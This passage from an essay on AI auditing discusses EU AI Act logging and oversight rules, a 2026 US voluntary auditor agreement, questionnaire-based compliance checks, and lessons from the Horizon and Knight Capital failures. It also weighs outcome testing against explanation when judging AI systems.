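The travel company's booking agent would probably not count as high-risk, but an agent that screened job applicants would. Even for high-risk systems, keeping logs for six months may not be enough, since Horizon's Callendar Square bug lasted five years. Articles 14 and 26 also require that people be able to understand and oversee the system, but do not prescribe a test of whether they can. An employer could train its staff without ever asking them to predict what the system will do.

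In early December 2026, six companies in the United States voluntarily agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December to monitor the safety of their models. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

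The agreement behind these deadlines is nonbinding, as Semafor noted in a passage quoted by Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). A company could also meet the first deadline by hiring an auditor with very little access. The value of an audit depends largely on whether the auditors can choose their own evidence, publish their findings and return to check the repairs.

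### Do audits become paperwork?

Critics of auditing argue that organisations learn to produce the documents auditors want and leave the system as it was. Current practice offers some support for this. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies commonly check compliance with the AI Act by questionnaire, and that two systems with similar answers can have very different faults. One may have no measure of accuracy, while the other has a good measure that nobody monitors after release.

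One program reads questionnaire answers about an AI system and identifies the specific fault. On 41 items from nine AI systems, it scored 0.83 out of 1 for accuracy, compared with 0.53 for the best alternative. It caught every case where the stated period for keeping logs was shorter than six months. However, a program that reads only questionnaires cannot detect that a company promising to keep its logs for a year deletes them after a month.

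An auditor can check whether old log entries are still retrievable by asking for one from 11 months ago. Most steps in the procedure likewise require the auditor to obtain something from the system or make it do something. These steps take longer than a questionnaire and can do harm if the auditor is careless. At a company in the STELLA workshop, a program installed partly for auditors helped stall the main server.

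The Horizon case gives the critics a better argument. Ernst & Young found and reported a real weakness, but little changed for a long time. An auditor has no power to make repairs, so an audit is useful only if someone with that power faces consequences for ignoring it. For example, a board could refuse to let a system handle payments until the auditor has repeated the failed test.

Organisations can test their auditors, as Marks and colleagues did, by planting a known fault in a copy of the system and seeing whether the audit finds it. An auditor who relies on documents will probably miss the fault.

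### Do tested outcomes matter more than explanations?

Another objection is that auditors spend too much effort on how a system works when they should measure how well it works. The philosopher Alex John London makes a version of this argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). For decades, doctors had good reason to prescribe aspirin before anyone knew how it worked, because they could see its effects. London argues that careful tests of a medical AI's accuracy can likewise justify using it without an explanation of its decisions.

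This is a strong argument about whether to adopt a system, and it fits the experiments in which explanations raised people's confidence more than their accuracy. An auditor with a limited budget will usually learn more from checking 300 results than from reading 300 plausible explanations.

Good outcomes are reassuring only for conditions similar to those in which they were measured. An engineer who knew how Knight Capital's eighth server would respond to a new setting could have predicted a failure that the firm's past orders did not reveal.

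Outcome tests are also a poor way to decide who caused a particular result. Suppose branches complete 100,000 sets of accounts in a year, software faults create false shortfalls in 10 of them, and theft or carelessness creates real shortfalls in another 10. The software is right 99.99% of the time and would score very well in an outcome test, but half of the 20 subpostmasters with shortfalls did nothing wrong. The only way to identify them is to trace each shortfall to its cause.
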